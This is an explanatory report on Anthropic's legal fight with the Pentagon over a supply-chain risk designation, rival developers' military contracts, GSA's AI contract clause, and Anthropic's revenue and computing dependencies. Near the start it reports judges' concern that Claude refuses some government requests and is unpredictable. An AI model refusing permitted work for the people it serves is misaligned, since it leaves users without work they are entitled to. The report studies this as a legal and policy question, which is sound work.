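The grounds Katsas gave at the start of the opinion concern Claude's behavior more than whether Anthropic can access the model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles the company wrote, and Amodei has said this gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". This training, the refusals government users had met, and the argument over the overseas operation persuaded Katsas that the Pentagon could not be certain Claude would perform as needed.

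Katsas and Rao had signaled this view when they heard the case on May 19. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Katsas said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

The evidence that discredited the Michael memo doesn't refute this argument, since nobody denies that Claude sometimes refuses requests. But the argument also applies to companies other than Anthropic. Other developers train their models to refuse some requests, and every large language model is hard to predict. A company could accept all of the Pentagon's contract terms and still sell a model that fits this description. The California record describes only one episode of refusals in any detail, which occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and did not involve Claude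 Gov.

Critics of the ruling have concentrated on motive. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic said the majority's rule gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), the legal commentator Kevin Frazier objected that the judges took key meanings from a dictionary, although Congress's own statements pointed to other kinds of threat. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk. The statute's wording offers some support to both sides. "Any person" sets no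 limit on who is covered, but Congress would hardly have needed the word "maliciously" if it meant to cover every product with built-in limits.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas at length on free speech. He agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted "only when the negotiations broke down". Katsas thought Hegseth's insults did not change this, because the post containing them was plainly about Anthropic's refusal to allow every lawful use.

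Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 favors Katsas because it tied the punishment to the contract before Amodei published his refusal. Lin's strongest evidence is the memo, in which Michael counted the company's press statements as part of the risk. Both motives were probably present, so the result can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Lin required the government to show that it would have done the same without the speech, while Katsas required Anthropic to prove that the speech had caused the exclusion.

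The judges were also reviewing different measures. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own supply chain. It explains much less well why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a military supplier could not buy it for its private business, and only Lin was reviewing those measures.

Katsas rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons, then given it a fair chance to object. That chance came after the decision, and the process was slow. On June 4, three months after the notice, Anthropic informed the court that it had received the Pentagon's answer to its request for reconsideration. The company now argues that Congress required Hegseth to give it notice and an opportunity to respond before the decision, and that he did neither.

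Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that Section 4713 did not authorize the Pentagon's action, so she did not need to decide the free speech claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she thought Anthropic "did fall within" the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. This appears to be an error for "did not", because otherwise she would have agreed with the majority on the point that divided them. Henderson had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing.

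### The case for the designation

Many outside groups filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The only outside brief for the government came from Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the conservative America First Policy Institute. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security, and that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

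This argument is serious because a commander who builds a plan around a tool needs to know beforehand that it will work, and a supplier's good intentions do not provide that assurance. Even without sabotage, an honest disagreement over a contract term during an operation could cause the same harm.

By itself, though, the argument supports only a decision to stop buying Claude. To justify a designation, the government has to explain why that would not be enough. Its lawyers argued that if the Pentagon only ended its own agreement, Claude could still come in through subcontractors. This has some force, because Claude reached classified networks inside another company's product. Lin replied that Michael's memo never mentioned the problem and that the ordinary rules on debarment already restrict subcontracts. The Pentagon could also have told its prime contractors, one contract at a time, not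 to build on Claude. Hegseth may have had good reasons to reject that option, but he did not record any.

### What the government may still do

Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can stop using Claude, end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, and buy from a competitor. She barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's ban, and she set aside the Section 3252 designation and the order to contractors. Officials can still take other measures, such as an ordinary debarment with notice and a hearing, if they have grounds for one.

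The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its contracts and from subcontracts for Pentagon work. It does not cover contractors' other business or civilian agencies. Together, the rulings allow Anthropic to sell to the Treasury or NASA and let defense firms use Claude for anything except Pentagon work.

The D.C. Circuit's decision matters more for other companies than Lin's ruling does. Lin's ruling binds the parties, but other judges don't have to follow it because it came from a trial court. The D.C. Circuit hears every challenge under Section 4713, so its reading of that statute applies nationwide. A future defense secretary in a similar dispute would have good reason to rely on Section 4713 and avoid Section 3252. The heads of other agencies could also use Section 4713 if they make the required findings. As things stand, an agency may exclude a supplier for refusing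 a term the agency considers essential to national security, even if the supplier has done nothing underhanded.

### How long relief took

Anthropic waited 27 days, from February 27 to March 26, for its first court order against the ban, even though Judge Lin was sympathetic and issued the order only 17 days after the company sued. Civilian agencies had needed only hours or days to cut Anthropic off, so the company was exposed for weeks before the court stepped in. Lin's final ruling came 181 days after the ban.

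The D.C. Circuit gave Anthropic no relief. On March 11, Anthropic asked the court to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case went on. Four weeks later, Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao refused because they were unwilling to manage the military's choice of AI supplier during a war, though they agreed to speed up the case. The court ruled against Anthropic on September 25, 200 days after the company had filed and more than three weeks after the Pentagon's own deadline for removing Claude. A win would have let Anthropic compete for the Pentagon's business again, but it would not have returned the business already lost, most of which had gone to other suppliers.

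The outcome of both disputes could still change. On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider, or the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case "en banc", with all its active judges taking part. The company warned that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote about the petition on November 20. A vote to rehear the case would not in itself lift the exclusion, so Anthropic would probably stay shut out of Pentagon work during the rehearing.

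The government's appeal in California has made less progress. On April 2, the government appealed Lin's first injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency suspension. The two sides then agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The D.C. Circuit has now ruled, and the government can cite its favorable opinion if the Ninth Circuit takes up the free speech and due process questions.

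## What have other AI developers agreed to, and what do the rules now demand?

By the end of April 2026, three of Anthropic's competitors had agreed to supply models for classified military work. OpenAI and Google accepted wording close to what Anthropic had refused, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also gave the Pentagon broad access. OpenAI kept more control over its models than Google did.

### OpenAI's agreement

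OpenAI made its agreement on February 27, the day the government broke with Anthropic. OpenAI published its main passages a day later and added to them on March 2. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) does not state the contract's maximum value.

The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI also named three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. The first two match Anthropic's restrictions, but the contract words them differently. Anthropic wanted to prohibit both uses, whereas OpenAI's contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control over a particular weapon, the clause does not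 forbid OpenAI's model from directing it.

The original passage on surveillance had the same weakness. It required the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment, the surveillance statutes and an executive order on intelligence, and it barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". Because it relied on existing law, it did not address Amodei's earlier objection that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance those laws never anticipated.

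The March 2 addition goes further by barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, expressly including tracking them through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". According to the anonymous account of the Pentagon's last offer to Anthropic, officials had wanted Claude to analyze that kind of data. If the account is right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI within three days what it had denied Anthropic. The wording covers only "deliberate" surveillance, so it would not apply if a model gathered more about Americans than its user intended, which Anthropic had also worried about. The Pentagon separately affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

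OpenAI's main defense of the deal was that it could enforce its limits. It runs the model in the cloud behind its own filters, which it can update, and its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers take part in the work. It does not install models on "edge devices", such as a drone's own computer, and it argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on such a device. It said other labs had relied mainly on usage policies, which was a fair criticism of Anthropic, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy. But the point about edge devices is weaker than OpenAI suggested, because a model in a data center could choose a target and send it to a weapon over a network. Only the filters, the staff and the contract could prevent this.

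OpenAI also said the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so that the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its own rules. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control mentions law and policy without a date.

OpenAI said it signed because the military needs strong AI models and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It said it had stayed out of classified work until its safeguards were ready. It asked officials to offer every lab the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it told them it opposed the supply-chain risk designation.

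Many people were unconvinced. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reported that critics were asking why the Pentagon would accept terms it had just rejected from Anthropic, and which side had given in. According to The Decoder, the phrase "all lawful purposes" left plenty of leeway. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the commentator thezvi called a demand for "all lawful use" highly unusual.

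The published text suggests that both sides made concessions. OpenAI let existing law set most of the limits, and the Pentagon accepted filters that OpenAI controls. The Pentagon's concession is surprising because Hegseth had complained about a supplier having a veto, and an automatic filter can interrupt an operation more abruptly than a phone call to Amodei. Perhaps officials objected less to a company being able to block a use than to its claiming the right to forbid lawful uses. They may also have trusted OpenAI more, or just needed another supplier quickly.

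The published passages permit the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system but do not promise it a newer one, so OpenAI could pause the training or release of new models without breaching those terms. This reasoning does not cover switching off a model the Pentagon already uses. The Pentagon depends on OpenAI to keep a cloud model available, whereas it can keep running its copy of Claude without Anthropic's help.

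### Google and xAI

Google amended its Pentagon contract on April 27 to make its Gemini models available on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The contract may be the one Google won in July 2025, which originally had a $200 million ceiling. Salcedo (2026) reported that the Pentagon was also adding two newer Gemini models to its AI portal that day, in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*.

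The details of Google's contract with the Pentagon are classified, and most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) reported that multiple sources had since confirmed the deal. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the two sides agreed that the military should not use Google's AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google cannot veto how the government uses it.

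This limit is weaker than either of Anthropic's. It would allow autonomous weapons with human oversight, and it can be read as allowing mass surveillance on the same condition. Google has no veto, so someone else will decide what oversight is "appropriate".

Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to a report by The Information cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Google must therefore do some continuing work on its models for the Pentagon, as well as let the Pentagon use them. Changing an existing model's settings is still a much smaller obligation than having to build or release a new model.

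Much less is public about xAI's agreement. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) and Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) both reported that xAI already had a deal for classified use when Google signed. xAI's 2025 agreement had the same $200 million ceiling as the others. It is unclear whether xAI asked for any limits, in the contract or in the system.

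### What employees and customers changed

More than 560 Google employees published an open letter on April 27 asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work of this kind. News of the deal came hours later, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Techstrong's *Google’s Gemini AI Cleared for Classified Pentagon Operations* reported more than 600 signers, including more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents.

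The letter did not stop the deal, and there is no sign that it changed the terms. Google amended the contract on the day the letter appeared, so the employees had little time to influence it. A spokesperson said afterwards that Google still held that AI should not be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", which is close to the contract's reported wording. A staff revolt in 2018, by contrast, led Google to give up a Pentagon contract.

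Concerns inside Google did affect a smaller project. In February, after an internal ethics review, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Bloomberg reported the withdrawal on the same day as the classified deal, according to Tom's Hardware. Google still got classified access two months after withdrawing. Anthropic might have been treated differently if it too had declined particular projects, but it wanted to sell Claude and limit how the buyer used it. Hegseth objected to those limits, whereas Google's withdrawal did not restrict how the Pentagon used anything it had bought.

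OpenAI faced its strongest public pressure from customers. After its deal, supporters of Anthropic pushed the Claude app past ChatGPT to the top of the App Store. According to The Decoder, this pressure led OpenAI to publish the details of the contract and answer questions on X, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, taking part. The stronger wording on surveillance followed on March 2. OpenAI said only that it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible, but the timing makes it likely that the backlash contributed to the change. If so, customers who could easily switch apps got more than the Google employees did, though they were also asking for less, since OpenAI could add a clause and keep its contract.

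### Why rivals make refusal expensive

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said of the Google deal that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. Any sensible buyer would want this, but each new supplier also makes it easier for the Pentagon to punish one of the others.

Suppliers can see that refusing a term loses them the sale, and that the military still gets the capability if a rival accepts. In that case, refusing keeps a company from taking part in a use it objects to, and perhaps protects its reputation, but doesn't prevent the use. The other suppliers would have to refuse too, and each of them can gain business by agreeing.

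OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI developers, which could have set a minimum for the industry. Google's agreement, two months later, was reportedly looser. Two contracts are not enough to show a trend, and the reports on one of them rely on anonymous sources, but looser terms are to be expected when suppliers bargain separately with one large buyer.

A supplier keeps some bargaining power even when it has competitors. A buyer that wants several suppliers has a reason to keep each of them, and officials returned to Anthropic in April when it had a model, Mythos, that they particularly wanted. A company with an ordinary product has less bargaining power. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* noted that the government's measures may affect innovation and competition at other American AI companies.

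Outsiders may find it harder to learn about the next dispute. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that the D.C. Circuit's decision could make contractors more careful about publicizing disagreements with the Pentagon. Anthropic's refusal became known partly because Amodei discussed it publicly. A developer that has seen the result might drop or keep a restriction without saying so publicly.

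### The government-wide AI clause

In January, Hegseth issued an instruction that included the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use." The General Services Administration tried something similar for civilian purchases in March but retreated after companies and others objected.

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It also barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A supplier would have had to turn off filters that enforced its usage policy, but not retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers that training produces. Refusals trained into the model could therefore have stayed. The draft also let the parties revise the license for individual orders,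 so a supplier with enough bargaining power might have kept some restrictions.

GSA published a second draft on June 17. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explained that the license was still irrevocable but now covered only the work defined in the contract or order. The draft also dropped the ban on policy-based refusals, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, which counted the ban and the earlier, broader license among the biggest practical problems for suppliers.

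GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a departure from its own acquisition regulation that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reviewed the changes made since June and mentioned none that would restore the broader license.

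The final clause overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). If an agency orders a kind of analysis that the supplier's usage policy forbids, the supplier could have trouble relying on that policy. Venable had advised AI providers to watch how broadly each contract or order describes the work. A developer with firm limits on use has to raise them before it signs.

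The clause also gives officials discretion they could use against a supplier they dislike. They may stop using a model at any time, whereas under the June draft a suspension lasted only until the supplier had fixed the problem. They may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could call some content ideological and refuse to work with the company behind it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor, but much less than in the earlier drafts. Jessica Tillipman said "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles".

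The clause's rules on new versions put little pressure on a supplier to release its next model. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explained that before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, it must make "reasonable efforts" to let the government try the successor alongside it for at least 30 days for a major version or 15 for a minor one. Because the duty begins only when the contractor replaces or withdraws a model, a company that stopped training, or held back a finished model, could keep supplying the old one without triggering it. If the contractor resells another developer's model and that developer retires it, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available.

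The license in the June draft supports the same conclusion, because it covered only "commercially available features" that the contract required. A model that the developer had withheld from every customer would be unlikely to qualify. If a model was already in service, the developer would find it much harder to withdraw it for safety reasons, since the license was irrevocable and the agency could say it had paid for the full term. The developer would then have to show that it had made reasonable efforts to offer a replacement, even if the only replacement was a newer model it considered more dangerous.

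The clause would not prevent a developer from barring its own staff from using a model. It applies to AI that the government buys, but not to tools that contractors use only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

### What Congress has done

In Section 1532 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress forbade the Pentagon to use or acquire certain AI systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The same act set up a team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to write guidelines for evaluating models the department might use in future, according to Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*. The guidelines are to cover performance, security and how developers document their work. They could make it more expensive to sell to the Pentagon,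 but neither they nor the ban requires a company to offer a new model.

Lawmakers have done less about how the military uses AI. At the end of April, Axios reported that Congress was "far from passing" limits on military AI, and warned that without them the companies' contracts could have loopholes. The annual defense bill would be a natural place to add such limits. The House process for fiscal 2027 began with H.R. 8800, the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman’s Mark*. The mark is a starting text for the committee's members to amend, and it doesn't bind the Pentagon or its suppliers.

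A statute would also narrow what existing contracts allow. OpenAI and Google let the Pentagon use their AI for anything lawful, so if Congress outlawed using AI to analyze purchased location data on Americans, for example, neither contract would allow it any longer. The Pentagon could not get around the ban by switching suppliers, as it could when Anthropic refused.

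## How much do AI developers depend on government money and on suppliers the government can press?

The leading AI developers earn very little from direct sales to the US government. They depend much more on corporate customers and computing suppliers that also do business with the government. The figures are clearest for Anthropic, because it had to publish its accounts in October 2026 before it could sell shares to the public.

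### Direct sales

The $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's two-year Pentagon agreement works out at $100 million a year. The company's revenue in 2025 was $4.585 billion, according to the research firm Sacra, which took the figure from Anthropic's filing. A full year at the ceiling would have been 2.2 percent of that. In 2026 the percentage fell every quarter, because sales grew and the ceiling did not:

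| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | One quarter of the yearly $100 million | Percentage of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.731 billion | $25 million | 0.53 |
| Second | $11.555 billion | $25 million | 0.22 |
| Third | $16.956 billion | $25 million | 0.15 |

In the third quarter Anthropic took in about $184 million a day, so the whole two-year ceiling equaled about 26 hours of sales.

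Anthropic also had government income outside the agreement, but its accounts give only a loose upper limit on the total. No single customer provided more than 10 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so no agency can have bought more than about $3.3 billion of its products directly in that period. The real figure is probably far lower, but an agency that gets Claude through a contractor would not appear as a customer.

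Anthropic also estimated in the filing that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in those nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. Enforcing its rules against ordinary customers could therefore cost Anthropic many times more than the Pentagon agreement was worth.

OpenAI's finances are less public. PitchBook (2026) reported that OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a share sale. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, noted that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 came out through the journalist Ed Zitron and not through a regulator. By March 2026 the Pentagon had committed about $2.0 million to OpenAI, roughly what 8,300 people paying $20 a month would bring in over a year. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August.

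The sums are even smaller relative to Google's revenue. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in about $350 billion in 2024, and $100 million is 0.03 percent of that. None of the three companies would have to change its plans if it lost only its Pentagon agreement.

### Customers who also sell to the government

Anthropic gave a sworn estimate that the government's measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. That means at least $2 billion, which is 20 times what the Pentagon agreement could pay in a year.

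How serious such a loss would be depends on when it came. Booth reported soon after the February ban that Anthropic's annual run rate, its current revenue projected over a year, was close to $20 billion. Losing $2 billion to $5 billion then would have cost it 10 to 25 percent of its sales. Sacra estimates that the run rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October, when the same loss would have been about 2.5 to 6 percent. The October range probably understates the risk, because Anthropic's sales to defense-related firms would also have grown if the government had not interfered.

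A dispute with one department could put so much money at risk partly because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from large customers. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and together they provided 74 percent of revenue. Companies that spend this much often hold a federal contract or supply someone who does, and their lawyers read government orders closely. The other 26 percent came from about 40 million smaller customers, most of whom have no government business to protect.

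Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue, or roughly $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. If one of them also sold to the military and dropped Anthropic to keep that business, Anthropic could lose more revenue than all its federal contracts brought in.

Anthropic described the mood of the hundred or more business customers who contacted it as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and said investors had raised similar concerns. The partner that replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration had a contract with Anthropic worth several million dollars a year. The description of customers' mood is Anthropic's own, and those who contacted it did not necessarily cancel. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that defense contractors had begun to review their reliance on Claude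 and that many were looking to end it.

Four technology trade associations described the contractors' difficulties to the appeals court in Washington. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said companies were spending time working out what social media posts required of them. The hardest cases involved products containing work that Claude helped to produce. A contractor can quickly cancel its Claude subscription, but it may not know which parts of its software Claude wrote, or whether it has to replace them.

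The regulations did not settle this. A determination under Section 4713 covers anything a contractor uses to perform the contract concerned, and the statute's definition of information technology includes products in which the technology is only "embedded or incidental". On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with the defense industry. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advised companies to ask their contracting officers or prime contractors what changes to expect.

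The associations were arguing Anthropic's side, but they also pointed out a drawback for the government. If an agency can turn a contract dispute into a national security finding, technology companies will reconsider whether federal work is worth the risk. Investors weighed this kind of risk long before 2026. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that venture capitalists used to avoid most startups with deep government ties because they thought politics and procurement were too volatile.

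### How Anthropic grew after the ban

Anthropic had feared losses from the ban, but its total revenue rose by 144 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, the first full quarter after the ban, and by another 47 percent in the third. Investors valued the company at $380 billion two weeks before the ban and at $965 billion three months after it.

These figures can't show what a lasting boycott would have done, because Judge Lin blocked the boycott and the general ban after four weeks. They do offer some evidence about the narrower exclusion, since the Section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout and the Pentagon was replacing Claude. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the department had already moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models. Anthropic could evidently lose most of the Pentagon's business and keep growing.

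The slowdown described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) probably had little to do with the dispute. The appeals court upheld the designation only five days before the quarter ended. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts had reduced revenue by about $600 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', customers' concerns about how long the company kept their data, and perhaps the season.

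Anthropic still warned investors in its prospectus that the ban and the designation might cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions", as quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. Customers might delay or decide against purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, and risks take up about 94 of this filing's roughly 300 pages, so the warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic expected large losses.

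PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion assumed revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. The company had taken in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Investors were therefore betting mostly on customers it did not have yet. This makes the warnings matter more, because officials can deter future customers even if all the existing ones stay.

### Why the February order threatened Anthropic's computing power

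Hegseth's order of February 27 against "any commercial activity with Anthropic" applied to the company's suppliers as well as its customers. Axios pointed out that Nvidia, which does business with the military, also sells Anthropic chips that Anthropic needs to survive. Taken literally, the order would have ended those sales. It would also have applied to the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all serve the military.

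Anthropic could survive without the Pentagon as a customer, but it needs chips and data centers to run Claude. Computing and infrastructure cost it $9.863 billion in the third quarter, or 58 cents for every dollar of revenue. That includes training and research as well as answering customers' requests.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power. About half is due before 2031 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. In the twelve months after September 2026, the company owes $69.8 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

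Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so losing a few billion dollars in sales would not have stopped it from paying its suppliers. A large supplier would be harder to replace. In the third quarter Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of computing power on short-term contracts at higher prices, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million. A company that suddenly lost a data center would have to look for a replacement in the same expensive market, and might not find enough computing power.

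The government can press some of these suppliers harder than others. Google's commitment to host Anthropic's models is worth at least $121.3 billion, about 14 percent of the total, and Anthropic leases Google's chips through Broadcom under a separate agreement. The State of AI cited reports that Anthropic is also paying SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power through 2029. If so, SpaceX receives about $15 billion a year, roughly a fifth of what Anthropic owes in the next twelve months. SpaceX launches satellites for the Pentagon and astronauts for NASA, so it has much more government business to lose, relative to its size, than Google does.

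There is no sign that the big suppliers obeyed the order. In November, customers could still buy Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Suppliers also kept signing contracts after the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon, since the $895.4 billion includes commitments Anthropic made after September 30. Anthropic was growing fast and running short of computing power, and its suppliers sold it more through the $5 billion of short-term purchases.

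The suppliers' lawyers had good grounds for advising them to keep doing business with Anthropic. A supplier that cut Anthropic off in the first week would have lost a very large customer over an order that the Pentagon had not yet put into a formal document. The formal letter that followed was much narrower than the order, and after receiving it Anthropic said that the designation could not restrict contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. The Congressional Research Service described the scope of the prohibition as disputed and wrote that the effect on Anthropic might depend partly on how its other clients responded.

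### Why the government stopped defending the order

Given the text of the statutes, the government had little choice but to concede that Hegseth had no authority for the boycott. Section 4713 lets an agency reject a supplier that fails its security requirements or risk rating, find that supplier unfit for a contract, or exclude it as a subcontractor. These powers, like the one in Section 3252, concern what the government buys, directly or through its contractors. None of them lets an official forbid Nvidia to sell chips to a private company for private use.

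The government also used the concession in its defense. Its lawyers argued that because Hegseth plainly lacked the power to give such an order, he could not have meant what he wrote, and the post had no legal effect for a court to review. Lin rejected this argument. Hegseth himself had issued the order, without qualification and effective immediately, and any company that kept dealing with both Anthropic and the Pentagon was violating it until she blocked it four weeks later. She reasoned that if officials could avoid review by exceeding their powers, the worst orders would be the hardest to challenge.

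The government's behavior in court gave the judge another reason for caution. At the first hearing, its lawyer would not agree to an injunction against this part of the order and said the department "will take action as needed". Hegseth had still not withdrawn the order when she struck it down in August.

Even if a court strikes it down, it may still have some effect because, as Lin noted, the Pentagon can quietly pass over companies that ignored it. She cited *Perkins v. Lukens Steel*, a 1940 Supreme Court decision, for the department's broad freedom to choose its contractors. A cloud company that lost a bid would know only that another company had won. To sue, it would have to show that it lost because of its business with Anthropic, and officials can usually point to price or technical quality instead.

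The law protects companies from government pressure on their suppliers if they can prove it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop the gun-rights group because of its views. The court held that the government can violate an organization's right to free speech by targeting its business relationships. Hegseth made Anthropic's case easier to prove by posting his order on X. A phone call to a supplier's chief executive would leave much less evidence.

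Lin raised quiet enforcement as a possibility but did not name a supplier that had lost a contract this way. The large cloud companies would be hard to pressure. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for its main cloud contract, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. Anthropic has committed to spend more than 13 times that amount on hosting from Google alone, although that commitment runs for longer and depends on Anthropic being able to pay. The Pentagon would also damage its own systems by driving one of the four away. A smaller data center company hoping for its first defense contract would have less reason to resist.

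Officials also have a stronger legal tool that they did not use against Anthropic in this dispute. The law that contains Section 4713 lets the secretaries of defense and homeland security and the director of national intelligence issue "exclusion or removal orders". An order applies to all the purchases the official oversees and can require agencies to remove products they have already installed. The official must first consult a federal council on supply chain security and give the company 30 days' notice. Such an order would alarm more customers than the Section 4713 designation has, but it would not stop anyone from selling chips to Anthropic.

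### Export controls, government shares, land and power

The government has other ways to affect a developer's access to computing power, and it has already used several of them for other purposes.

Export controls have had the most direct effect so far. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled them for all customers, including Americans. Fortune reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the following weekend to argue against the restrictions. The department later lifted them, and Anthropic restored the models.

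The export restriction legally compelled Anthropic, and the possibility of another one puts pressure on the company. The prospectus warned investors that similar actions could follow. The restriction let officials reach every customer of the two models at once without help from suppliers, whereas the February ban could not reach them all. But an export control can only stop a company from supplying a model, not make it train or release one.

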